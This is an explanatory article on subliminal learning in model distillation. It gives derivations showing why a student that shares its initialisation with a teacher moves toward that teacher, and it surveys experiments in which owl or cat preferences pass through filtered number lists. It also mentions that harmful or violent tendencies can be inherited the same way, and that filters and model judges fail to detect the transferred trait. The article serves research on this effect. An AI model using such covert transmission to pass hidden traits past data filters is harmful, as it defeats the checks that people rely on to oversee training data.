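# Shared initialisation and distillation: why a student trained on a related teacher's outputs drifts toward the teacher

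## What does it mean for a student to learn from a related teacher?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that are not apparent in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, a language model with a liking for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy of the same original model developed the same liking after training on those lists. In this literature, a trait is any such behaviour of the teacher, from a favourite animal to a tendency to give harmful answers.

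Cloud and colleagues tied the effect to shared initialisation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) restate the theoretical argument that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initialisation in a direction aligned with the teacher. The argument does not depend on what the outputs are about, so it could apply even to lists of numbers.

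### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A neural network turns an input into outputs using its parameters, the numbers that scale and shift the signals passing between layers. A small classifier of handwritten digits has a few hundred thousand parameters, and a large language model has billions. A model's parameters form a vector, usually written θ, so the model is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. If the student and teacher have the same design, the distance between them is the ordinary distance between their points.

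The initialisation is the set of parameters a network has when training starts. When developers train a network from scratch, they start from random numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, which has already been pretrained on a large body of text, so it starts from the base model's parameters.

Training also needs a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs depart from their targets. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

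$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In distillation, the targets come from the teacher's outputs, and the teacher's parameters do not appear in the calculation. The training procedure therefore never measures whether the student's parameters move toward the teacher's.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called the softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one:

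$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. In a language model, the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in a text.

### Soft and hard labels

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described distillation under its present name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The paper started from the observation that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A hard label identifies an image only as a 2. A soft label is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. For one 2, the teacher may give a chance of one in a million that it is a 3 and one in a billion that it is a 7, while for another 2 these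 figures may be reversed. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s.

Probabilities that small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature $T$ for both models during training. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for that class and $q_i$ is the student's. Every class contributes to the update, and the gradient is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

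"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tests distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors on those images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. In another experiment, the images used for distillation contained no 3s. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after one correction to the constant that its last layer adds to the logit for 3.

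That result resembles subliminal learning, but it has a simpler explanation. The student never trained on an image of a 3, but it learned to match the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of every other digit, so its targets contained information about 3s. The method also didn't depend on a shared initialisation, since a smaller network cannot start from a larger one's parameters. Hinton and colleagues recommended thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular parameter values. Subliminal learning is hard to reconcile with that view, because what the student learns from the teacher's outputs seems to depend on the parameter values.

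Language models can be distilled with soft or hard labels, and Tang and colleagues use both. In their soft-label distillation, the student generates a continuation of some text, and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities over the full vocabulary, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In hard-label distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains to predict it token by token. Each token is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over enough draws in the same context, the hard-label gradient equals the soft-label gradient at temperature 1, but a real dataset holds a limited number of draws, and any filter changes which of them remain.

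### What makes two models related

In the strictest sense, a teacher and student are related when they start from identical parameters. For example, a developer might fine-tune one copy of a base model to make the teacher, then train a second copy on the teacher's outputs. The teacher displacement is the total change that fine-tuning makes to the teacher's parameters. Developers have a practical reason to use related models, since starting the student from parameters derived from the teacher often makes distillation work better, as Kitkana and Arora (2026) note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

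"The same model" can also have a looser meaning, and Tang and colleagues distinguish the possibilities using Pythia, a family of small open language models. Two Pythia models may start pretraining from the same random values but train on the text in different orders, or start from different random values and train on the text in the same order. Either way, their parameters differ by the end of pretraining. If a developer then fine-tunes a teacher from one and a student from the other, the two do not share an initialisation in the sense the theoretical argument requires, even if pretraining began from the same random values.

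Models built on different checkpoints, or saved snapshots, of the same training run are an intermediate case. A teacher built on the checkpoint at step 85,000 and a student built on the one at step 143,000 have different parameters but share the first 85,000 steps of training. The distance between parameters is undefined for models of different sizes, such as Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, because their layers differ in number and width and one set of parameters can't be subtracted from the other.

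### The owl experiment

In the best-known demonstration, researchers instructed a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to show a strong preference for owls and had it generate only number sequences. They removed any reference to animals from the sequences and trained a student on the rest. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), an Italian news report on the study, the student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without that training. Hughes (2026) covered the same work for Live Science in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, whose headline comes from the finding that models can also inherit violent tendencies this way.

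Those are press accounts of a single study, so they add no independent evidence. Several groups have since repeated the experiment with open models and described strict filtering of the teachers' answers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) asked each teacher to continue a short series of integers. They kept an answer only if it contained no words and consisted entirely of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, and they collected 30,000 such answers for each animal. After training on these numbers, both students, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama, named the target animal more often than before.

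A baseline taken before training can't rule out that fine-tuning on thousands of number lists changes a model's answers about animals, whoever wrote the lists. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in a replication with cats and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The untrained model chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose it in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher chose it in 91.1%. The preference therefore came from the cat-loving teacher's numbers rather than from fine-tuning on numbers in general.

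Training on a teacher's number sequences passes on the teacher's preference more strongly to some students than to others. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent.

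In the usual set-up, the teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the teacher as a reference model plus an instruction such as "You love cats", and the student as the same reference model fine-tuned on the teacher's filtered answers without the instruction. This teacher has exactly the parameters from which the student starts, so its displacement is zero, and an argument about moving toward the teacher's parameters does not apply as it stands. A teacher that acquires its preference through fine-tuning does have a displacement, and Blank and colleagues report that the effect appears with such teachers too.

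### The digit classifier

Numbers written by a language model might still hint at owls in some way that people overlook, but such hints are much less likely in a second experiment by Cloud and colleagues. This experiment is small enough for a researcher to repeat a hundred times, as Kitkana and Arora did. Their network takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and produces 13 logits. It has about 270,000 parameters. Ten of the logits stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three, called auxiliary outputs, have no assigned meaning.

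1. Draw one set of random parameters and give an identical copy to the teacher and the student.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 MNIST images, with a loss that depends on the ten class logits alone.
3. Generate 60,000 images of noise, with the brightness of every pixel drawn at random.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise images.
5. Show the student the 10,000 real test digits and read its answers from its ten class logits.

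The auxiliary outputs receive no training signal in the second step, but they still change because the network computes them from the same hidden layers as the class logits, and learning to classify digits alters those layers. In the fourth step, the student trains on noise images without digits or labels, and the loss ignores the teacher's class logits. The loss compares the two models' probabilities over the three auxiliary outputs. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, each noise image supplies only two independent numbers.

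In this case, the trait that passed from teacher to student is the ability to read digits. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, Kitkana and Arora's students averaged 55.28% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%, so a figure from any single run deserves some caution, but even the worst student scored well above chance.

The student learned from the teacher through its hidden layers. The weights that connect the last hidden layer to the ten class logits don't affect the auxiliary outputs, so they receive no gradient from the student's training and keep their random starting values. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a network with a single hidden layer. Their student reached 75.16% accuracy under the normal procedure and 73.11% when only the layers below the outputs could change. When the layers below the outputs were fixed, it scored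 8.37%, the same as with no distillation. A student that started from different random parameters than its teacher reached 9.52%, no better than guessing.

### The puzzle

Blank and colleagues say the central mystery of subliminal learning is that meaningless data can transmit a meaningful trait. Hadley and Gultepe distinguish two ways in which a preference might alter a list of numbers. A semantic shift would come from associations that the model learned from text. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. A non-semantic shift would come from accidental connections among the weights, and these connections mean nothing outside that model.

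If the shift were semantic, a careful reader should be able to find the trait in the data. Cloud and colleagues tried several methods, including using other language models as judges, and Hadley and Gultepe report that none could identify the trait from the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe then added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. The noise should have obscured learned associations and weakened a semantic signal, but the shift in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They do not claim that this proves accidental connections explain the entire shift, and the result does not rule out a smaller semantic part.

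Learned associations cannot explain the digit classifier result, because the auxiliary outputs have no assigned meaning and the noise images do not resemble digits. Yet training the student to match two auxiliary outputs per image changed its hidden layers in a way that helped it recognise handwritten digits. In Li and colleagues' runs, this happened only when both networks started from the same random values.

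## Why does one training step move the student toward the teacher?

The student begins training with the same parameters the teacher started with, so every difference between the two models' outputs at that point comes from the teacher displacement. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small gradient step on those differences moves the student toward the teacher, or at worst leaves the distance unchanged to first order, whatever the outputs are about. "To first order" means ignoring terms that depend on the square or higher powers of a small change. The proof takes only a few lines of linear algebra. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate it in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which extends the digit experiment to quantum neural networks, and they read it as a local result that covers the student's first update near the shared start.

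### From the displacement to the outputs

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_T$ the teacher's parameters after its own training. The teacher displacement is $d = \theta_T - \theta_0$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of every output the student has to match on every training input. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, this list has 180,000 numbers, with three auxiliary outputs for each of 60,000 noise images.

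The Jacobian, $J$, is a matrix with one row for each number in that list and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one parameter rises, with the network at $\theta_0$. For the digit classifier, $J$ has 180,000 rows and about 270,000 columns. Nobody needs to write this matrix down to train a student, but it makes the argument easy to follow. The teacher's outputs are

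$$f(\theta_T) = f(\theta_0 + d) = f(\theta_0) + J d + r$$

The product $Jd$ adds up the effects of all the parameter changes on each output, treating each effect as proportional to the size of the change. The remainder $r$ is the error from this approximation, since a network's outputs curve as its parameters change. Halving the displacement halves $Jd$ but cuts $r$ to about a quarter, so for small displacements $r$ is much smaller than $Jd$ unless $Jd$ is itself close to zero. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $Jd$.

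### The step on a squared error

Suppose the student's loss is half the squared difference between the two lists of outputs:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_T)\rVert^2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the half is there to cancel a factor of two. By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss is $J^\top (f(\theta) - f(\theta_T))$, where $J^\top$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. At the shared start this becomes

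$$\nabla L(\theta_0) = -J^\top\big(f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_0)\big) \approx -J^\top J d$$

With learning rate η, the student therefore moves by

$$\delta = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_0) \approx \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The inner product of $\delta$ and $d$ shows whether this movement leads toward the teacher. To calculate it, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add the results. A positive answer means that the two directions are less than a right angle apart, and a negative one means that they are more than a right angle apart. Here

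$$d^\top \delta \approx \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,(Jd)^\top (Jd) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative because it is a sum of squares multiplied by a positive learning rate. This holds whether the inputs are digits, noise or lists of numbers.

$J$ converts the teacher's change in parameters, $d$, into a change in outputs, and $J^\top$ converts the difference in outputs back into a change in the student's parameters. Both conversions use the same matrix because both models start from the same parameters, so the inner product of the student's step with $d$ is $\eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. If the student's Jacobian were some other matrix $K$, the step would be $\eta K^\top J d$ and its inner product with $d$ would be $\eta (Kd)^\top (Jd)$, which can have either sign.

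A positive inner product doesn't quite settle whether the distance falls, since a step in a good direction can still overshoot. The squared distance from the student to the teacher after the step is

$$\lVert d - \delta\rVert^2 \approx \lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 + \eta^2\,\lVert J^\top J d\rVert^2$$

The middle term reduces the distance and the last one increases it. The last term contains the square of η, so if $Jd$ is not zero, the middle term is larger in magnitude when the learning rate is small enough.

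### A model with two parameters

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a single output, $\theta \cdot x = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. The student and the teacher both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (2, 1). The student trains on one input, (1, −1), with a learning rate of 0.1.

1. The teacher's output on this input is 2 − 1 = 1, and the student's is 0.
2. The Jacobian is the input itself, (1, −1), because raising the first parameter by a small amount raises the output by the same amount and raising the second lowers it by the same amount. So $Jd$ = 1, which is exactly the difference in outputs. (The model is linear, so there is no remainder.)
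3. The step is the learning rate times the difference times the input: 0.1 × 1 × (1, −1) = (0.1, −0.1).
4. The student's distance from the teacher was √(2² + 1²) = 2.236. It is now √(1.9² + 1.1²) = 2.195.

The student's second parameter moved from 0 to −0.1, away from the teacher's value of 1. The student's overall distance from the teacher still fell because the change in the first parameter reduced it by more than the change in the second increased it. The theorem is about the displacement as a whole, so individual parameters can move away from the teacher's values, and in a large network many may.

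The step direction, (1, −1), is also about 72 degrees away from the direction to the teacher, (2, 1). The theorem guarantees only that this angle is at most 90 degrees. A large enough step can also overshoot. In this example, the squared distance to the teacher after the step is 5 − 2η + 2η², so the distance falls for any learning rate η below 1.

### The same argument for cross-entropy

Distillation usually compares probabilities rather than raw outputs, as in the digit experiment and soft-label training of language models. The argument still works, with one extra matrix in the middle.

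Let $J$ now be the Jacobian of the logits on a single input, and let $q$ and $p$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities. At temperature 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logits is $q - p$, so the step is

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top (p - q)$$

The teacher's logits differ from the student's by about $Jd$. To first order, the softmax turns a small change in logits into a change in probabilities through a matrix $\Lambda$:

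$$p - q \approx \Lambda J d, \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{Diag}(q) - q q^\top$$

$\mathrm{Diag}(q)$ has the student's probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting gives a step of $\eta J^\top \Lambda J d$, whose inner product with the displacement is $\eta (Jd)^\top \Lambda (Jd)$. To see that this can't be negative, write $v$ for $Jd$, the list of logit changes, and expand:

$$v^\top \Lambda v = \sum_i q_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i q_i v_i\Big)^2$$

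This is the average of the squared logit changes minus the square of their average, with each class weighted by its probability. That makes it a variance, which is never negative, so the symmetric matrix in the middle is what mathematicians call positive semidefinite. In the squared-error case, that matrix was the identity.

Suppose the student gives each of three auxiliary outputs a probability of one third, and the teacher's logits are higher by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The variance of those changes is 0.06. The formula predicts teacher probabilities of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, and the exact softmax gives 0.437, 0.324 and 0.240, so the approximation is close for changes of this size. If the teacher's logits were all higher by 0.3, the variance would be zero and the student wouldn't move, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

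The choice of loss makes little difference at this stage. The KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's has the same gradient as the cross-entropy, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student's parameters. For soft-label distillation, Tang and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. When the two sets of probabilities are close, both divergences are approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}(Jd)^\top \Lambda (Jd)$, so their first steps are the same to first order. A temperature other than 1 can change the step's direction as well as its length, because it changes the softmax probabilities and therefore $\Lambda$. The new $\Lambda$ is still positive semidefinite, so the step's inner product with the displacement still can't be negative.

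### How directly the step points at the teacher

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive the cross-entropy form for a language model and then compare the direction of the first step with the teacher's actual displacement. Comparing directions across billions of parameters would be unwieldy, so they freeze the model and train only a steering vector, a list of 3,584 numbers added to the model's internal activations at every token position in most of its layers. The student's vector starts at zero. The teacher's vector makes the model favour an animal such as a cat or a raven, and they limit its magnitude so that the first-order approximation stays reasonable.

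They write $F$ for the average of $J^\top \Lambda J$ over the training text, a matrix known as the Fisher information. The first step therefore points along $Fd$, which is generally not the direction of $d$. The difference is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of $F$, a set of directions $u_i$ at right angles to one another that $F$ only stretches or shrinks, each by its own factor $\lambda_i$. If the displacement has component $\delta_i$ along direction $u_i$, then

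$$Fd = \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i u_i, \qquad d^\top F d = \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i^2$$

None of the factors $\lambda_i$ is negative, so the second sum isn't either, which gives the theorem again. The first sum shows how the direction of the step differs from that of the displacement. Components that strongly change the output probabilities on the training text have large factors and make up a larger share of the step than of the displacement, while components that hardly change those probabilities almost disappear from the step.

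In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the first step was poorly aligned with the teacher's vector. Exact soft labels didn't help. With enough data, their gradient had almost the same direction as the gradient from hard labels, and both were similarly far from the teacher's vector. Chen and colleagues then estimated $F$ and partly undid its effect on the first step, which brought the step much closer to the teacher's vector for all five animals they tried. They used the teacher's vector to choose the strength of the correction for each animal, so this method can't recover an unknown vector. But the improvement is good evidence that $F$ causes much of the misalignment, as the derivation implies. They trained only a few thousand numbers in the student, and the angles could be quite different when every weight can change.

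### Lowering the teacher's own loss

The argument so far shows that the student's parameters move closer to the teacher's, but in the digit experiment the student also got better at the task the teacher had trained on. To explain this, we need a second result: the student's step lowers the teacher's training loss $L_T$, even though the student never trains on it. For the digit teacher, $L_T$ is the cross-entropy on labelled images. This result needs the further assumption that the teacher reached its parameters by one small gradient step on $L_T$.

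For a small step $\delta$, the change in the teacher's loss at the student's parameters is

$$L_T(\theta_0 + \delta) - L_T(\theta_0) \approx \nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top \delta$$

If the teacher took a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta_T$, its displacement is $d = -\eta_T \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, so the gradient of its loss is $-d/\eta_T$. Putting in the student's squared-error step gives

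$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top \delta \approx -\frac{1}{\eta_T}\, d^\top \delta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The teacher's loss therefore falls, or stays the same to first order. Kitkana and Arora describe this using two gradients, both taken at the student's parameters. The trait gradient is the gradient of the teacher's loss, and the distillation gradient is the one the student follows. When their inner product is positive, a small step down the distillation gradient also lowers the teacher's loss.

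A real teacher takes hundreds or thousands of steps, each from a different point. Its displacement is the sum of them all, and this sum need not line up with the gradient of its loss at the start. The two-parameter model can show what goes wrong. Suppose the teacher trains on two examples: input (1, 0) with target 2, and input (0, 2) with target 2. Its loss is the sum of half the squared errors,

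$$L_T(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\theta_2 - 2)^2$$

which is 4 at the start and 0 at (2, 1). A teacher trained until its loss stops falling ends up at (2, 1), the same place as before. The student's first step on the input (1, −1) again takes it to (0.1, −0.1), closer to the teacher. But at that point the teacher's loss is ½(1.9² + 2.2²) = 4.225. The student has moved toward the teacher and become worse at the teacher's task.

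Now let the teacher take only one step, with a learning rate of 0.25. The gradient of its loss at the start is (−2, −4), so the teacher moves to (0.5, 1). On the input (1, −1) its output is −0.5, and the student's step is 0.1 × (−0.5) × (1, −1) = (−0.05, 0.05). This time the teacher's loss at the student's new parameters falls from 4 to 3.906. The formula predicts a fall of 0.1, close to the actual fall of 0.094.

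Li and colleagues work through the single-step case for the digit classifier and show what happens to the class logits. Suppose the teacher takes one gradient step on one labelled image. Write $J_z$ for the Jacobian of the ten class logits on that image, $J_h$ for the Jacobian of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image, and $g$ for the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the class logits. The teacher's displacement is $-\eta_T J_z^\top g$. After one squared-error step on the noise image, the student's class logits on the labelled image change by

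$$J_z \delta \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top (-g), \qquad M = J_z J_h^\top$$

Li and colleagues call $M$ a cross-task kernel. It measures how strongly a training step on each auxiliary output, for the noise image, changes each class logit for the digit. The vector $-g$ is the change in logits that would lower the loss fastest, and $MM^\top$ is positive semidefinite, so to first order the change in the student's logits either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. One copy of $M$ comes from the teacher's step and the other from the student's, and the two match because shared initialisation gives both networks the same Jacobians at the start.

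The guarantee in this form covers only the image the teacher trained on. If the teacher takes one step on a whole batch, the batch's total loss falls, but the loss on some images may rise. Accuracy on new digits depends on how well the teacher's improvement generalises. Li and colleagues call the single-step case a simplification that doesn't describe full training.

### What the proof assumes

For the student to move closer to the teacher, the proof needs five conditions:

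1. The student and teacher have the same architecture and the same starting parameters.
2. The teacher displacement is small enough for $Jd$ to outweigh the remainder $r$.
3. The student takes a small step of plain gradient descent.
4. The targets are the teacher's actual outputs on the student's inputs.
5. $Jd$ is not zero, or for cross-entropy, the changes it makes to the logits alter the probabilities.

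The single-step teacher is an extra condition that only the conclusion about the teacher's loss requires.

A shared initialisation puts the student near the teacher, provided that the teacher hasn't moved far. It also means that the path from the student to the teacher is the same one the teacher took. The claim about distance requires only that the student start near the teacher, so Kitkana and Arora describe the theory as applying to a student initialised sufficiently close to the teacher. The claim about the teacher's loss also requires the student to start where the teacher's single step began.

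If the teacher is too far from the shared initialisation, a training step can move the student away from it. Take a model with one parameter, θ, whose output on some input is θ − θ². The student starts at θ = 0, where the slope is 1, so raising θ slightly raises the output. A teacher at θ = 0.5 has an output of 0.25, so the student raises θ and moves toward the teacher. A teacher at θ = 2 has an output of −2, so the student lowers θ and moves away. In the second case, the linear approximation gives the wrong sign for the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs, because the output rises and then falls between θ = 0 and θ = 2. How far is too far depends on how sharply the particular network's outputs curve, so there is no general rule.

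The argument assumes plain gradient descent, which many experiments don't use. Kitkana and Arora, and Zhang and Chen, train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each parameter. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, moving every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. This can turn a step toward the teacher into a step away from it. In the two-parameter model, suppose the teacher is at (1, 2) and the student trains on the input (3, −1) with a learning rate of 0.1. A plain gradient step takes the student to (0.3, −0.1) and reduces its distance from the teacher from 2.236 to 2.214. Adam's first step takes it to (0.1, −0.1) and increases the distance to 2.285.

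The proof no longer rules out Adam leading away from the teacher, but this doesn't mean that it usually does. Subliminal learning also doesn't depend on Adam. Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed between copies of Pythia-160M under stochastic gradient descent, which takes plain gradient steps on random batches of data, though it needed a much higher learning rate. The preference also passed when they trained all of the model's weights, so the effect occurs with the kind of update that the proof describes.

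The fourth condition is harder to meet with hard labels, because a single randomly drawn token can push the student in the wrong direction. For $N$ independent tokens, Chen and colleagues show that the step is proportional to $Fd$ minus a random error with mean zero and covariance of about $F/N$. Up to the same constant factor, the step's inner product with the displacement $d$ therefore has mean $d^\top F d$ and standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d^\top F d / N}$.

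With hard labels, the theorem holds on average over many draws, but not for each one. The quantity $d^\top F d$ is about twice the KL divergence per token between teacher and student. If that divergence were 0.001, the random scatter from a single token would be about 22 times larger than the average pull toward the teacher, so a step on one token would be almost as likely to move the student away from the teacher as toward it. With 10,000 independent tokens, the average pull would be about 4.5 times larger than the scatter, and a step away from the teacher would be rare. Tokens in the same sequence aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

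The fifth condition fails when the teacher has changed only in ways that don't affect the student's targets. For example, the digit classifier's 2,560 weights from the last hidden layer to the class logits have only zeros in their columns of $J$. If the teacher's training had changed those weights alone, $Jd$ would be zero and the student would have nothing to learn from. In practice the hidden layers change as well. The first-order effects of several changed parameters on the outputs can also cancel out by chance. The remainder $r$ then determines whether the step moves the student toward the teacher or away from it.

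### What "regardless of content" means

Under the theorem, no choice of inputs can make the student's first-order movement lead away from the teacher, because $\lVert Jd\rVert^2$ can't be negative. How far the student moves does depend on the inputs, because $J$ is the Jacobian on those inputs. People often summarise the theorem by saying that the student moves toward the teacher regardless of what the training data is about, which leaves out this dependence.

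The two-parameter model again makes this concrete. With both models starting at (0, 0), the teacher at (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the starting distance is 2.2361. Different inputs then give different first steps:

| Input | Teacher's output | Student's step | Distance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 1.8385 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 2.1954 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 2.1954 |
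| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | (0.001, −0.001) | 2.2356 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | none | 2.2361 |

Reversing the input from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) leaves the step unchanged. The step multiplies the input by the teacher's output, and both change sign, so the changes cancel. This is why the content of the input can't reverse the movement. An input can still move the student very little, like (0.1, −0.1), or not at all, like (1, −2), on which the two models give the same output.

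With many inputs, $\lVert Jd\rVert^2$ is a sum with one term for each input, and every term is zero or positive. If a developer distils on soft labels and filters out suspicious inputs, the sum may shrink but can't become negative. Filtering can therefore weaken the pull toward the teacher, but eliminates it only by removing every input with a nonzero term. The guarantee is weaker for hard labels, where a filter may reject a text because of the tokens the teacher happened to draw. The remaining tokens are then a biased sample of the teacher's probabilities, so the random errors may not average out to zero.

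The choice of inputs also matters greatly in real networks. Li and colleagues trained students to classify digits using several kinds of image, and random noise gave the best accuracy. Real MNIST digits worked less well, even though the teacher had learned from such digits, and images with shuffled pixels or a single constant value did worse still or failed. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they varied only the prompts given to a teacher biased toward cats. Students trained on its number sequences chose the cat in 90.8% of answers, compared with 63.1% for random gibberish, 34.3% for medical questions and 3.2% without any bias.

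Li and colleagues' explanation is that noise affects a wide range of a network's internal features, while structured inputs affect fewer and so overlap less with the features that the teacher's task changed. In the single-step formula, less overlap means a smaller $M$ and a weaker effect. The rankings fit this explanation, but they come from students at the end of training, after many steps rather than one. In the language-model experiment, changing the prompt also changes what the teacher writes, so the gap between numbers and medical answers may partly reflect how much the cat preference altered each kind of text.

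## Which of the teacher's behaviours can the outputs pass on?

A student can move closer to the teacher's parameters and still move away from the teacher on a particular behaviour. In the two-parameter model, the student's first step on the input (1, −1) moved its parameters from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), closer to the teacher's (2, 1). On the input (0, 1), which the student never trained on, each model's output equals its second parameter. The student's output on that input therefore went from 0 to −0.1, further from the teacher's output of 1.

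More training on (1, −1) makes the student's output on (0, 1) worse. Each step raises the first parameter and lowers the second by the same amount, and removes a fifth of the remaining gap between the two models' outputs on the training input. The student ends at (0.5, −0.5), where its output on (1, −1) is 1, the same as the teacher's, so the loss is zero and the parameters stop changing. Its distance from the teacher has fallen from 2.236 to 2.121, but its output on (0, 1) is now −0.5, further from the teacher's than its initial output of 0.

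### The null space

No training method could have done reliably better with that one input. Teachers at (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1) all output 1 on (1, −1), so they would all give the student the same target, but on (0, 1) they output 1, 0 and −1.

These teachers differ from one another by multiples of (1, 1), and adding any multiple of (1, 1) to a model's parameters leaves its output on (1, −1) unchanged. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the null space of the Jacobian: every $v$ for which $Jv = 0$. The teacher displacement splits into a part that the training outputs depend on and a part in the null space, at right angles to each other:

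$$(2, 1) = (0.5, -0.5) + (1.5, 1.5)$$

The student recovered all of the first part and none of the second.

This is a theorem for linear models. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and trains on a linear teacher's soft labels until it converges, with steps small enough to treat training as continuous. If there are at least as many training inputs as weights, the student almost surely ends with exactly the teacher's weights. With fewer inputs, it ends at the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, which is the closest point to the teacher that it can reach by adding multiples of those inputs. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extend the result to a student that starts anywhere. It ends at its starting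 point plus the projection of the initial gap between teacher and student onto that span, so it keeps its starting values in the null space. In the example, this gives (0.5, −0.5).

Phuong and Lampert add that closeness in weights and closeness in predictions are separate matters. A little more algebra shows how a particular trait fares. Let $t$ be the gradient of some score for the trait, such as a language model's logit for "owl" after a question about its favourite animal. To first order, the teacher's training changes this score by $t^\top d$. The student's first squared-error step changes it by

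$$t^\top \delta \approx \eta\, t^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,(Jt)^\top (Jd)$$

Unlike $(Jd)^\top (Jd)$ in the theorem about distance, this inner product can have either sign, because $Jt$ and $Jd$ are different vectors. In the example, $t$ is (0, 1), $Jt$ is −1 and $Jd$ is 1, so the score changes by −0.1. If $t$ lies in the null space of $J$, the score doesn't change to first order. But if the teacher took a single gradient step that raised this score, $d$ is a positive multiple of $t$, so the student's score cannot fall to first order. This agrees with the one-step result about the teacher's loss.

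In a real network the null space can be very large. The Jacobian for Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier has 180,000 rows and about 270,000 columns, so its null space has at least 90,000 dimensions. Only two of the probabilities for each noise image are independent, which raises the minimum to about 150,000. More than half of the independent directions in which the teacher could have moved would therefore leave the student's targets unchanged to first order. This count doesn't measure how much of the teacher's actual displacement lies in those directions. A nonlinear network's Jacobian also changes as its parameters change, so a direction that has no effect on the outputs at the start may have one later.

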